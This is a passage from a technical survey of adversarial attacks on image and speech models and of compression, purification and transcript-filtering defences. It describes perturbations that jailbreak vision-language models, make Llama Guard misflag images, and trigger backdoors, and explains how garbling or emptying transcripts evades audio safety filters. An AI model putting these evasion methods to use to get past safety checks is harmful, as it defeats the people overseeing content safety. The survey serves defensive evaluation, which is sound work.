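In 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy studied how JPEG compression affects adversarial images. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested JPEG as one of several ways to transform an input before classification. According to *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), this early work modestly improved robustness.

The gains from compression came from tests in which the attacker ignored the codec or could not account for it. Attackers usually compute a perturbation from the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. The codec's rounding step blocks this calculation because its output stays constant between boundaries and then jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere, and so is the gradient that reaches the pixels. An attack that follows this gradient fails to find harmful perturbations,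 even though they still exist.

In 2017 Shin and Song showed that an attacker could bypass the JPEG defence by replacing JPEG's rounding, which hides the gradient, with a smooth approximation. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many other published defences also worked mostly by hiding the gradient, an effect now known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

### How to test a defence fairly

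The remedy is adaptive evaluation, with an attacker who has planned for the defence. In the notation used so far, B is the processing path, now with a codec in it, and m is the model. Let y be the correct answer and L a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. An unprepared attacker looks for a small δ that maximizes L(m(x + δ), y). A prepared one maximizes

L(m(B(x + δ)), y).

If B contains rounding, the tester needs a substitute for its gradient. The simplest is the straight-through approximation. The test runs the real codec to obtain z = B(x + δ), but when it computes the gradient it treats the codec as if it had changed nothing:

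∇ₓ L(m(B(x + δ)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(m(z), y), evaluated at z = B(x + δ).

This works because a decoded picture closely resembles the original, so a perturbation direction that causes errors on one usually causes errors on the other. A more elaborate test is to train a neural network to imitate the codec and use that network's gradient.

Some defences also use chance, for example by picking a new JPEG quality or a new crop for each upload. A perturbation that defeats one random choice may fail on the next. The matching test is expectation over transformations, which looks for a perturbation that works on average:

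maximize E[L(m(t(x + δ)), y)], with t drawn at random from the set T of transformations the defence may apply.

In practice the tester draws N transformations and averages their gradients, (1/N) Σ ∇ₓ L(m(tᵢ(x + δ)), y). A codec with a fixed quality setting always gives the same output for the same input, so the tester doesn't need to average over it.

Räber and colleagues ran several such tests on codecs placed in front of ResNet50, an image classifier, using ImageNet photos. The table gives the share of photos the classifier labelled correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 4 levels. Hyperprior and CRDR are learned codecs, which are neural networks trained to compress and restore pictures.

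| Attack | JPEG | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 78.7% | 61.7% |
| Ignores the codec | 65.7% | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Uses the codec's gradient (for JPEG, a smooth version) | 8.7% | 78.8% | 35.9% |
| Straight-through | 18.7% | 10.9% | 56.4% |
| Imitation network | 5.2% | 1.0% | 47.6% |

An attacker unaware of the JPEG step lowered the classifier's accuracy by fewer than five points, while the best-prepared attacker left the classifier almost useless. Hyperprior looked invulnerable to an attack that used its own gradient, but an attack through the imitation network cut accuracy to 1%. When the researchers replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, the attack did about as badly, so the gradient had carried no useful information. Because a single test can be this misleading, the fair score for any defence is the lowest number in its column.

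CRDR held up better, and Räber and colleagues attribute this to realism, meaning that the codec fills in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where it has discarded the original. They tested this by comparing two settings of CRDR. After 400 rounds of attack, the classifier labelled 19.2% of photos correctly with the realistic setting and 7.7% with the less realistic one, a small advantage in absolute terms. The 35.9% in the table overstated what the codec could withstand because those attacks ran for only 10 rounds. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also found that learned codecs defended better than JPEG and lost much of their benefit once attackers used gradients through the codec.

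### Vision-language models and unprepared attacks

Many recent tests on vision-language models use attackers who did not plan for compression, yet the protection it provides still ranges from near-total to almost none. In *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026), the perturbation made Qwen-VL, an open model, answer harmful requests. *MissClick* (2026) covers models that locate buttons on a screen for an agent. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) covers false positives, using perturbations that made the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision flag harmless pictures.

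Two other papers, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) and *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on freely available models and then uses it on a different one.

| Study | Models | Success without JPEG | Success after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
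| Li and colleagues | Qwen-VL | 92% | 6% |
| *MissClick* | OS-Atlas | 75% | below 21% |
| *Grounding-Driven Attack* | eight, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | 43% | 29% |
| Wang and colleagues | four open models | 89% | 70% |
| *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78% | 71% |

These rates measure different effects, so they can be compared only within a row. The drop from 92% to 6% came at quality 90, a mild setting, and quality 50 did not lower the rate further. Some of the remaining 6% may be requests that Qwen-VL would have answered anyway. Li and colleagues also found that a slight blur reduced success to 9%, and that shrinking the picture by a tenth and enlarging it again reduced it to 10%. Mild random noise left it at 91%. Noise leaves the perturbation in place, whereas the other operations smooth away fine detail, so this attack probably depended on very fine detail.

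Transfer attacks seem more likely to survive compression. They have to fool a model the attacker could not examine, so they cannot rely on that model's particular response to fine detail. Wang and colleagues attribute their attack's survival to larger structures in the picture, which fits with JPEG's use of larger step sizes for fine detail. The newest result is the least encouraging for defenders. On six commercial models, the attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) still succeeded 80% of the time after compression at quality 75, compared with 56% and 64% for two earlier methods. The test used only 100 pairs of pictures per model, but the difference between 80% and Qwen-VL's 6% is far too large to be due to chance.

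Adversarial perturbations can survive JPEG compression even if the attacker did not design them to. Compression helps most against perturbations fitted closely to one model, and much less against those that work on many models.

### Vision-language models and prepared attacks

Fewer studies test attackers who planned for the defence. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with a backdoor, a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers with a particular input. JPEG reduced the attack's success to 0% at every quality tested, but success returned to between 82.5% and 93.0% when the attacker allowed for compression. Blurring was an even weaker defence, with attack success of 97% to 98%. An attacker who has tampered with the model has an unusual advantage, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary perturbations.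 The pattern nevertheless matches what happened to JPEG on ImageNet.

Purification with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, gives better results. The defence adds random noise until it masks the perturbation, and the generator then restores a clean picture. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DiffCAP, a method that adds noise in small steps and stops when the image encoder's representation of the picture barely changes from one step to the next.

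Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on captions written by LLaVA-1.5, scored by their agreement with captions from people. Without a defence, an ordinary attack cut the score from 125.9 to 11.3. With DiffCAP, clean pictures scored 122.2, and an attack that combined a gradient substitute with expectation over transformations lowered this only to 114.9. A trainable version of JPEG also did fairly well, but only against attackers unaware of it.

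The adaptive result for DiffCAP is promising, but the attacks do not seem to have been at full strength. Adding expectation over transformations should make an attack on a random defence at least as strong, yet it made the attack weaker in four of the eight combinations of model and dataset. Earlier diffusion defences also have a poor record in adaptive testing. Räber and colleagues recount that Lee and Kim broke one purifier and then tested their improved version only against the attack that had broken the first. In their own small test of the improved version, Räber and colleagues reached an attack success rate of about 72%, using a larger perturbation.

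Purification also damages text in pictures. On questions that require reading, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 37.1% to 28.3% with DiffCAP and to 20.9% with DiffPure, an older purifier. This is a problem for safety checks that have to read a sign or a screenshot.

Many papers still don't test attackers who prepare for the defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), which proposes a defence for the image encoder CLIP, tests only attackers who have the public model and are unaware of the defence, and describes this as a realistic deployment scenario. Such attackers exist, but JPEG is a public standard, so an attacker can also plan for it without knowing whether a service uses it. *MissClick* more carefully states that its results do not establish robustness against an attack optimized through the compression step.

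### What compression is worth to a service

Lossy compression can stop adversarial perturbations computed for the exact pixels of an uncompressed file, including old ones copied from the internet. It needs no retraining and very little computing time, and many services recompress pictures anyway. For this to work, a service has to give the decoded picture to both the safety check and the model.

Compression also lowers accuracy, by an amount that varies with the task. In *MissClick*, compression at quality 75 lowered accuracy on clean screenshots from 84.20% to 79.25% for OS-Atlas, but only from 88.29% to 87.50% for a second model, UGround.

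Compression does not guarantee protection against a prepared attacker. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the protection from preprocessing in general as "typically partial under adaptive attackers". A service estimating its risk should therefore assume that compression gives no protection against an attacker who has studied it, even though it may stop some attacks.

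The main alternative is adversarial training, in which developers train the image encoder on perturbed pictures until it gives stable results. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared encoders on captioning when each pixel value could change by up to 4 levels. The perturbations lowered the caption score from 121.30 to 12.86 with ordinary CLIP, and from 106.33 to 92.06 with AdvXL-H, an adversarially trained encoder. AdvXL-H did worse than CLIP on clean pictures, and the gap was again largest for text. Accuracy on questions about writing in clean pictures was 20.96% with AdvXL-H and 42.86% with CLIP. Adding a codec does not necessarily help either. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers, accuracy fell for all of them.

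### Perturbations that protect pictures

Some people add perturbations to their own photos to stop others from using them without consent. Compression can weaken this protection. A social network may recompress a protected photo with no hostile purpose, and a company that collects photos to train a model can recompress them deliberately to remove the protection.

Unlearnable examples are one such protection. The owner adds a faint pattern to the photos that predicts the correct label so easily that a model trained on them learns the pattern instead of the subject. The model then performs badly on ordinary photos. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, found that earlier versions put most of the useful pattern into high frequencies. Removing those frequencies with a low-pass filter, which keeps only coarse detail, made the photos usable for training.

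Their own method trains a neural network to generate perturbations that work across the full spectrum. At each training step it deletes a randomly chosen band of frequencies from the perturbed picture and requires the remainder to stay unlearnable. This is the same idea as expectation over transformations, applied here to protect a picture. A second term rewards an even spread of energy by maximizing the entropy

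H(δ) = −Σ P(u, v) log P(u, v),

where P(u, v) is the share of the perturbation's energy at one frequency. A third part ties the high and low frequencies together, so that the strong effect of the former carries over to the latter.

A classifier trained on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 images with this protection still performed close to random guessing, while three earlier methods lost much of their effect after filtering. However, Cai and colleagues used only 32 × 32 pixel images, from CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, and a phone photo leaves a trainer far more detail to work with.

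*DP^2-VL* (2026) perturbs private photos to protect them from being used to teach a vision-language model people's identities and affiliations. The perturbations partly survived JPEG compression, which damaged them more at quality 50 than at 75. Diffusion purification weakened them noticeably more than JPEG did.

*Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reversible protection that hides a copy of the original photo inside the protected one, so that the owner can recover the original later. Lossy recompression could damage this hidden copy even if the protection itself survives.

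Someone who protects a photo with an adversarial perturbation is also a defender whose method is public. They have to choose the perturbation before uploading the photo, while anyone who collects the photo can try new codecs, filters and purifiers for years to remove it.

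## Speech recognition: attacks on the recognizer and checks on its transcript

Services that accept speech often convert it to text and run a text filter on the transcript alone. The filter's accuracy therefore depends on whether the transcript matches what a person, or the main model, would understand from the same recording. Researchers have shown for about a decade that the two can differ, first with distorted commands and later with adversarial perturbations like those used against image classifiers.

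### From waveform to words

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures the voltage at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly take 16,000 measurements a second and store each one as a 16-bit number. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, such a recording can represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, which covers most of what makes speech intelligible.

Most recognizers then cut the recording into frames of around 20 milliseconds and compute how much energy each frame has at each frequency. Together, these measurements form a spectrogram, a chart of sound energy by time and frequency. The software usually groups the frequencies into bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Some systems reduce each frame further, to a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Each of these steps discards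 detail. Other recognizers, such as Wav2Vec2, skip the spectrogram and apply learned filters to the raw waveform.

A neural network, the encoder, turns the frames into vectors that describe the sounds in context, and a decoder turns the vectors into text. In one common design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the network gives each frame a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. The decoder merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks, so the sequence `hhe_ll_lo`, with `_` for a blank, becomes "hello". Many sequences reduce to the same text, and the probability of a text is the sum over all of them:

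P(text) = Σ y₁(π₁) × y₂(π₂) × … × yₙ(πₙ), summed over all sequences π that reduce to the text.

Here yᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of symbol πᵢ in frame i. OpenAI's Whisper instead has an encoder that takes in 30 seconds of sound at once and a decoder that writes the text token by token, using both the sound and the tokens already written. Both designs search for the most probable text, so a small change in the sound can switch the output between two candidates with similar probabilities.

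The usual measure of a recognizer's mistakes is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I count the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "meet me at nine" and the transcript reads "meet me at fine today", the rate is 2/4, or 50%. It can exceed 100% when a recognizer inserts many words that nobody said.

### Commands that people cannot understand or hear

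Speech recognizers discard parts of the audio that a human listener may rely on. Removing those parts from a spoken command can make it sound like noise to a person while a machine can still recognize it. Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on mobile devices in *Cocaine Noodles*. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) then tested it in a conference room, with loudspeakers about three metres from two phones running Google's recognizer. They added background noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall, and paid people online to transcribe the same commands.

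| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, distorted | People, normal | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The distortion worked well for the wake phrase but failed for the emergency call, which people understood more often than the phones did, perhaps because it is so familiar. The commands worked when played over the air to ordinary phones, but only from within 3.5 metres, and anyone in the room would have heard a strange noise. With full knowledge of a recognizer, Carlini and colleagues could also make commands that almost nobody understood. A detector they trained on the audio identified their attacks with 99.8% accuracy.

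Ultrasonic commands remove the noise as well. People cannot hear frequencies above about 20 kHz, and recording equipment contains a filter that should remove them. But microphones and amplifiers are slightly non-linear, so their output contains a small copy of the squared input:

output = A × s + B × s².

Suppose the sound is an ultrasonic tone of frequency f whose strength follows a speech signal m(t), so that s = (1 + m(t)) × cos(2πft). Since cos² averages ½ over each cycle, the squared term contains

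(B/2) × (1 + m(t))² = B/2 + B × m(t) + (B/2) × m(t)².

The middle term is the speech, at audible frequencies. The shift happens inside the microphone, before the filter, so the filter removes the ultrasound and keeps the speech. This differs from aliasing, which occurs during sampling and is prevented by the filter.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect in *DolphinAttack* (2017) with a 2 kHz tone carried on a 20 kHz one. The sound in the air had components at 18, 20 and 22 kHz, and the microphones' output also contained a 2 kHz component. They then tested spoken commands on seven recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now and Alexa, across 16 device models. At least one kind of command worked on every model, but the maximum distance ranged from 2 centimetres for one iPhone to 175 centimetres for another. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), a similar attack succeeded every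 time on an Android phone at three metres and 80% of the time on an Amazon Echo at two metres.

These commands reach a text filter as ordinary words, with no sign that nobody in the room spoke them, so a defence has to examine the sound or change the hardware. The m(t)² term helps with detection because it leaves a distortion that is much weaker in normal speech. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier working on the recording could detect their commands. Checking who is speaking helped less. Siri was supposed to respond only to its owner, but after the team trained it on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices also activated it.

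### Computed perturbations and real rooms

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered existing recordings instead of creating new sounds, as the distorted and ultrasonic attacks do. They had full access to the recognizer, Mozilla's version of the CTC system DeepSpeech, and computed a small perturbation that made it output a sentence of their choice. The method succeeded every time on 100 recordings with ten target sentences each. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the speech, which means its peak was about 1/35 as high.

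The method could also make the recognizer transcribe classical music as speech, and speech as silence. Silence was the easiest target, requiring a perturbation whose peak was less than 1/170 of the speech's peak. It is also the result that matters most for a safety check, because a text filter can't block anything in an empty transcript. But the attack worked only on digital files. Playing a file through a loudspeaker and recording it again removed the effect. A little random noise also removed it, unless Carlini and Wagner had designed the perturbation to withstand noise.

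Listeners could still hear these perturbations. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid them better by using auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. For each moment of a recording, a model of hearing gives a threshold θ(k) at each frequency k, below which a listener notices nothing. The attack adds a penalty of

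max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

for each frequency, where p(k) is the level of the perturbation. The perturbation can then be fairly strong where the speech is loud, and has to be very weak elsewhere. MP3 encoders use the same property of hearing to decide what to discard.

Surfaces in a room add echoes to a recording, each a delayed, weaker copy of the sound. The pattern of echoes depends on the room's shape and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. An attacker rarely knows these details, so Qin and colleagues computed their perturbations with expectation over transformations, the technique for testing randomized image defences, using simulated rooms as the transformations. They tested the perturbations on Lingvo, a Google speech recognizer, in 100 other simulated rooms.

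| Perturbation | Exact target sentence in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise | Same question, unaltered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Masked | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| Computed for rooms | 63% | 100% | 6% |
| Computed for rooms and masked | 50% | 83% | 6% |

Without room echoes, the masked perturbations succeeded on all 1,000 recordings, and listeners noticed noise in the altered recordings hardly more often than in clean speech. Perturbations had to be much stronger to survive the echoes, and most listeners heard the stronger versions. These had worked only in simulation.

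*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) tested a related method in a real room with a portable speaker and a laptop microphone. The best version, computed over more than 700 simulated rooms, produced the exact target sentence in 4 of 10 plays, and listeners still heard it as noise. With only ten plays, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The word error rate against the target averaged 9% over all ten plays, which implies about 15% for the six misses. A version computed without room simulation never succeeded.

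An attacker who has the model can add a precise, nearly inaudible perturbation to an uploaded file. When the sound had to cross a room, the attacks in these studies succeeded only with perturbations that listeners could hear, or with ultrasound at short range.

### Current recognizers

Newer systems than DeepSpeech and Lingvo cope far better with ordinary noise because their developers trained them on much more speech. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested whether this also protects them against computed perturbations. Whisper's largest model had a word error rate of 1.6% on clean audiobook recordings. White noise as loud as the speech raised it to 32.6%, while a computed perturbation with only 1/56 of the speech's amplitude raised it to 45.3%.

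Making Whisper output a chosen sentence was harder, but it worked on 14 of 17 recordings for the largest model and on at least half for every other size. Whisper detects the language before transcribing, and attacks that misled only this detector were especially effective for some languages. They pushed the error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian. All these attacks changed digital files and required access to the model, which anyone can download.

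Commercial recognizers are not open in this way, so an attacker needs a transfer attack. Zhang, Mi and colleagues tested one in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* in November 2026. Their perturbations target the encoders that many recent speech systems share, and garble speech rather than plant a chosen sentence. The table shows word error rates on English recordings for four recognizers that the team did not use to compute the perturbations.

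| Recognizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Computed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| Doubao ASR | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |

The perturbation's amplitude was about 1/6.5 that of the speech, much higher than in the Whisper tests, so a listener would probably notice it. But random noise of similar strength did little damage, which means the perturbation's pattern caused the errors, not its loudness.

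Cleaning the audio helped only partly. On a second set of English recordings, the perturbation raised VibeVoice's error rate from 1.4% to 104%. Two speech denoisers reduced it to 43% and 38%, and AudioPure, a diffusion purifier, reduced it to 22%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a new speech tokenizer, an encoder that turns sound into units for a language model, to represent noisy and clean speech the same way. In a task that required understanding spoken commands, a small language model using it scored 62.4 under attack, compared with 35.0 for the best existing tokenizer. Further training on examples of this attack raised the score to 77.9. The test perturbations came from other encoders, so the result does not cover attacks that target the new tokenizer.

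Attacks do not reliably transfer between recognizers. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations computed for a family of CTC recognizers did not transfer to a small Whisper model. One explanation is that Whisper processes a mel spectrogram, while the others process the raw waveform. Whisper's long window also lets it use the unaltered speech before and after an altered passage. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) found that most earlier methods also transferred poorly in the other direction, although its own method did better.

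Closely related models share more weaknesses. A company may adapt a public recognizer to its own recordings and keep the result private, but *TransferBreaker* (2026) found that perturbations computed on the public version worked almost as well on the private one. Keeping an adapted copy of Whisper private therefore does not reliably protect a safety check that uses it. Comparing transcripts from two recognizers of different designs would expose many older perturbations, but the November 2026 results suggest that a single perturbation can garble both transcripts.

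### The transcript as a checkpoint

An attacker can evade a text filter by garbling the transcript, without controlling its exact wording. Olivier and Raj point out that someone could upload hateful speech with a perturbation that garbles the transcript, while people who play the recording still hear every word. Conversely, a harmless recording could be perturbed so that its transcript is hateful, causing a false positive.

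How much this matters for a voice assistant depends on what the main model receives. If the model works from a transcript, the check can use the same one, so that A(x) and B(x) are identical. Garbling the speech then also garbles the request, and any planted command appears in the text being checked. This guarantee is lost if the check runs a second recognizer, or the same one on a differently processed recording. It is also lost if the main model takes in the sound directly, because the check is then applied to a text that the model never receives. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) note in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* that most voice audio has also passed through a lossy codec by the time it reaches a model. The codec is one more step at which the check's input and the model's can diverge.

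Ordinary recognition errors matter too, and the word error rate is a poor measure of their effect because it counts every word equally. If a recognizer drops "not" from "do not take both pills together", it makes one error in six words and reverses the advice. Moderation rules often depend most on names, slang and rare words, which a recognizer may replace with more common ones.

Even a perfect transcript omits the speaker's tone, identity and age, and sounds such as a scream or a gunshot. Without tone, a joke and a threat can look the same. Many platforms have rules about these things. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) uses the published policies of more than 20 services for podcasts, calls, messages and live streams to build a catalogue of audio risks, including harmful sounds and imitations of public figures. Some rules depend on both the words and the voice. A sentence that is acceptable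 from an adult may break a rule in a child's voice, and a false claim may be more serious in a politician's cloned voice.

### Separate guards for sound and words

Kang and colleagues built a check, also called AudioGuard, with two parts that run in parallel. SoundGuard scores the waveform from 0 to 1 on each of many cues, including a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire or forced entry. ContentGuard transcribes the recording with Whisper-Large-v3 and passes the text to TextGuard, a small language model that scores it for risks such as fraud, harassment and self-harm.

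Simple rules then combine the scores. For example, a service could block a recording if

s(public figure) ≥ τ₁ and c(misinformation) ≥ τ₂,

where s comes from SoundGuard, c comes from TextGuard, and τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. An operator can change a rule without retraining either part, and can see which cue triggered a block. The thresholds need care, though. Average accuracy on the team's own benchmark was 87% with every threshold at 0.5, but 36% at 0.1 and 40% at 0.9.

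That benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, contains 13,535 English recordings and translated versions in 16 other languages. It includes harmless recordings with suspicious features, such as sirens in films. The comparison systems were general-purpose audio models that received the recording directly, with a prompt to identify the speaker and judge the content. An answer to a speech recording counted as correct only if both parts were right.

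| Accuracy on speech recordings | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 93.6% | 93.4% | 84.6% |
| Speaker | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |
| Both | 83.2% | 35.7% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3, since superseded, judged the content as well as AudioGuard did. Almost the entire difference between them came from identifying the speaker, which SoundGuard was trained to do from a fixed list of names. The result supports using a dedicated voice detector for rules about impersonation, but it does not show that general audio models are poor at judging what people say.

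On recordings without speech, AudioGuard scored 87.6%, Gemini 3 74.9% and GPT-Audio 72.0%. Their averages across these tests, a third set of synthetic voices and four outside benchmarks were 87.1%, 74.0% and 67.2%, respectively. Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On the synthetic voices, AudioGuard scored 89.0% for getting both parts right but only 79.0% for the sound alone, which is impossible if both scores describe the same answers. The large differences on speech are more convincing than the smaller ones elsewhere.

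The benchmark also cannot be used to measure how often transcript checks fail in everyday use, because Kang and colleagues kept an unsafe recording only if existing moderation tools had passed its transcript. TextGuard's 93.6% does suggest that many of these transcripts contained enough evidence and that the earlier tools had missed it.

A text filter trained on clean writing can also make mistakes on the odd spellings, missing punctuation and wrong words that a recognizer produces. To handle these errors, TextGuard was trained on texts that had been converted to speech with a synthesizer and then transcribed. This raised average accuracy on two sets of recordings from 91.7% to 94.8%, which removed more than a third of the errors. The method needs no new recordings or labels, so it is an inexpensive improvement for any service that filters transcripts.

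It prepares the filter for ordinary mistakes, but not for a transcript that an attacker has chosen or emptied. AudioGuard scored 95.3% on AdvWave, a benchmark of adversarial recordings, but nobody had designed those recordings to fool AudioGuard. An adaptive evaluation would target AudioGuard's Whisper recognizer, and the tests on earlier Whisper models give little reason to expect it to resist.

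TextGuard's performance also varied by language. The team trained it only on English and measured its F1 score, which falls when a check misses unsafe content or flags harmless content. The score was 0.86 for English, 0.69 for French and 0.56 for Hindi. Training on English raised the score in all 17 languages, but a service with many Hindi speakers would need more than English training.

AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording on a single graphics processor. Over the internet, Gemini 3 took 3.2 seconds and GPT-Audio took 2.5, though part of the difference is network delay. Any of these times is acceptable for an uploaded podcast, but even 1.4 seconds is a long pause in a live conversation. A voice assistant would have to either wait for the verdict or start answering before it arrived.

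## Audio codecs: what they remove and what they carry through

Different services compress voice recordings with different lossy codecs. According to Roh and colleagues, messaging apps re-encode voice notes as Opus, internet calls use Opus or the older G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3. Most of these codecs discard sound that people are unlikely to notice, and attackers try to hide perturbations in that same sound. Compression therefore removes many perturbations, as it does in images, but others pass through almost intact, and some tests have made the protection look stronger than it is.

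### How MP3 and Opus use a model of hearing

MP3 commonly makes a CD-quality recording 75% to 95% smaller. Codecs of this type split the sound into frequency bands and use a model of human hearing to set how precisely they store each band, as Brandenburg, Faller and colleagues describe in *Perceptual Coding of High-Quality Digital Audio*.

The model estimates masking, which Qin and colleagues used to hide their perturbations under louder speech. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, a tutorial review, describes one standard version that computes the masking thresholds of tones and noise-like sounds separately, extends each to the neighbouring bands, and combines them with the quietest level people can hear in silence. A loud sound can also mask a quieter one shortly before or after it.

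The encoder then rounds the values in each band, which adds noise. It tries to keep this noise below the masking threshold, so that nobody hears it. Each extra bit per value lowers the noise by about 6 decibels, so a band with level L and threshold T needs roughly

bits per value = (L − T) / 6, or none if L is below T.

Suppose one band of a voice recording has a level of 60 decibels and a masking threshold of 42, so it needs about 3 bits per value. This loud band masks a neighbouring band, giving it a threshold of 40 decibels. The neighbouring band's level is only 35, so it needs no bits. A 30-decibel perturbation in the quiet band disappears along with everything else there. A 45-decibel perturbation in the loud band largely survives because it is stronger than the rounding noise.

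Opus builds much of this knowledge into its format. Valin, Maxwell and colleagues (2013), in *High-Quality, Low-Delay Music Coding in the Opus Codec*, explain that its music mode splits sound into frequency bands roughly as wide as the ear's own. It stores the energy of every band, which preserves the overall shape of the sound, and then shares the remaining bits among the bands by a fixed rule that favours low frequencies. If a band gets no bits, the decoder fills it with a copy of lower frequencies, scaled to the stored energy. The result sounds natural, but the band's original pattern is lost, along with any perturbation or faint trace that a detector of synthetic speech might use.

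Opus has a separate mode for most speech, based on linear prediction, which estimates each sample from the ones before it. At its narrowest setting, Opus samples the sound 8,000 times a second, so it drops everything above 4 kHz.

These models describe human hearing, and recognizers respond to some sounds that people cannot hear. Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, altered only masked parts of recordings. In their comparison of attacks, this changed the transcripts of 74% to 90% of the recordings, depending on the method and the recognizer (DeepSpeech, Sphinx or Google's service of the time). A codec that discards masked sound could therefore remove perturbations but also cause errors in the transcripts of harmless speech.

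### Comparing transcripts before and after processing

In 2021, researchers turned the fragility of perturbations into a detector. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribed each recording twice, once as it arrived and once after a lossy transformation g. With C as the recognizer, the detector flags a recording x if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t.

CER, the character error rate, is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer transcript. The threshold t sets how large a difference the detector tolerates. In one example, a perturbation made a recognizer transcribe "this is no place for you" as "hey google". After the detector lowered the recording's sampling rate and then restored it, the recognizer returned the original sentence. Harmless recordings usually gave nearly the same transcript before and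 after this change.

Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations: rounding samples to fewer bits, lowering and restoring the sampling rate, filtering, converting the sound to a mel spectrogram and back, and linear predictive coding, which is related to Opus's speech mode. They did not test MP3 or Opus. The detector was right 95% to 100% of the time against attacks that planted a chosen sentence, including those of Carlini and Wagner and of Qin and colleagues, and 83% to 92% of the time against an attack that only garbled the transcript.

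They also tested attackers who knew the transformation and looked for perturbations that gave the same false transcript before and after it. When the detector used rounding, resampling or filtering, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, against perturbations with peaks between 1/160 and 1/43 of the speech's peak. With a peak of about 1/30, the detector was still right 95.5% of the time using mel conversion and 86% using linear prediction. It failed completely only when the peak reached about 1/6 for mel conversion and 1/7 for linear prediction, which listeners would plainly hear. These two transformations rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech, so an attacker has to change that description and not just the fine detail of the waveform.

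Later tests were less favourable. Wu and Rajan ran WaveGuard on their masked alterations and got detection scores of 0.52 to 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, they also got only 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, for which Hussain and colleagues had reported at least 0.99. Some of the difference therefore probably came from how Wu and Rajan set up the detector.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) tested smoothing, filtering and lower sampling rates as defences. With these defences, a speech model classified at most 4% of recordings correctly when attackers had full knowledge of the defence. AudioPure, the paper's own defence, kept accuracy at 84% against one class of fully informed attack. By 2023, the evidence was against simple transformations, but it did not show whether a codec that rebuilds speech from a learned description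 could do better.

### Neural codecs and residual vector quantization

In a neural codec, trained networks replace most of the rules that engineers wrote for MP3 and Opus. An encoder network turns each short frame of sound into a vector, a list of numbers. The codec replaces this vector with entries from codebooks, which are learned lists of vectors, so the file needs to store only each entry's position in its codebook. A decoder network then turns these entries back into sound.

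A single codebook would have to be enormous to describe speech accurately. Residual vector quantization uses several small ones instead, and each encodes what the previous one left over. Let E be the encoder, G the decoder, and Qₖ the step that picks the nearest entry in codebook k. With N codebooks, the codec computes

r₁ = E(x)
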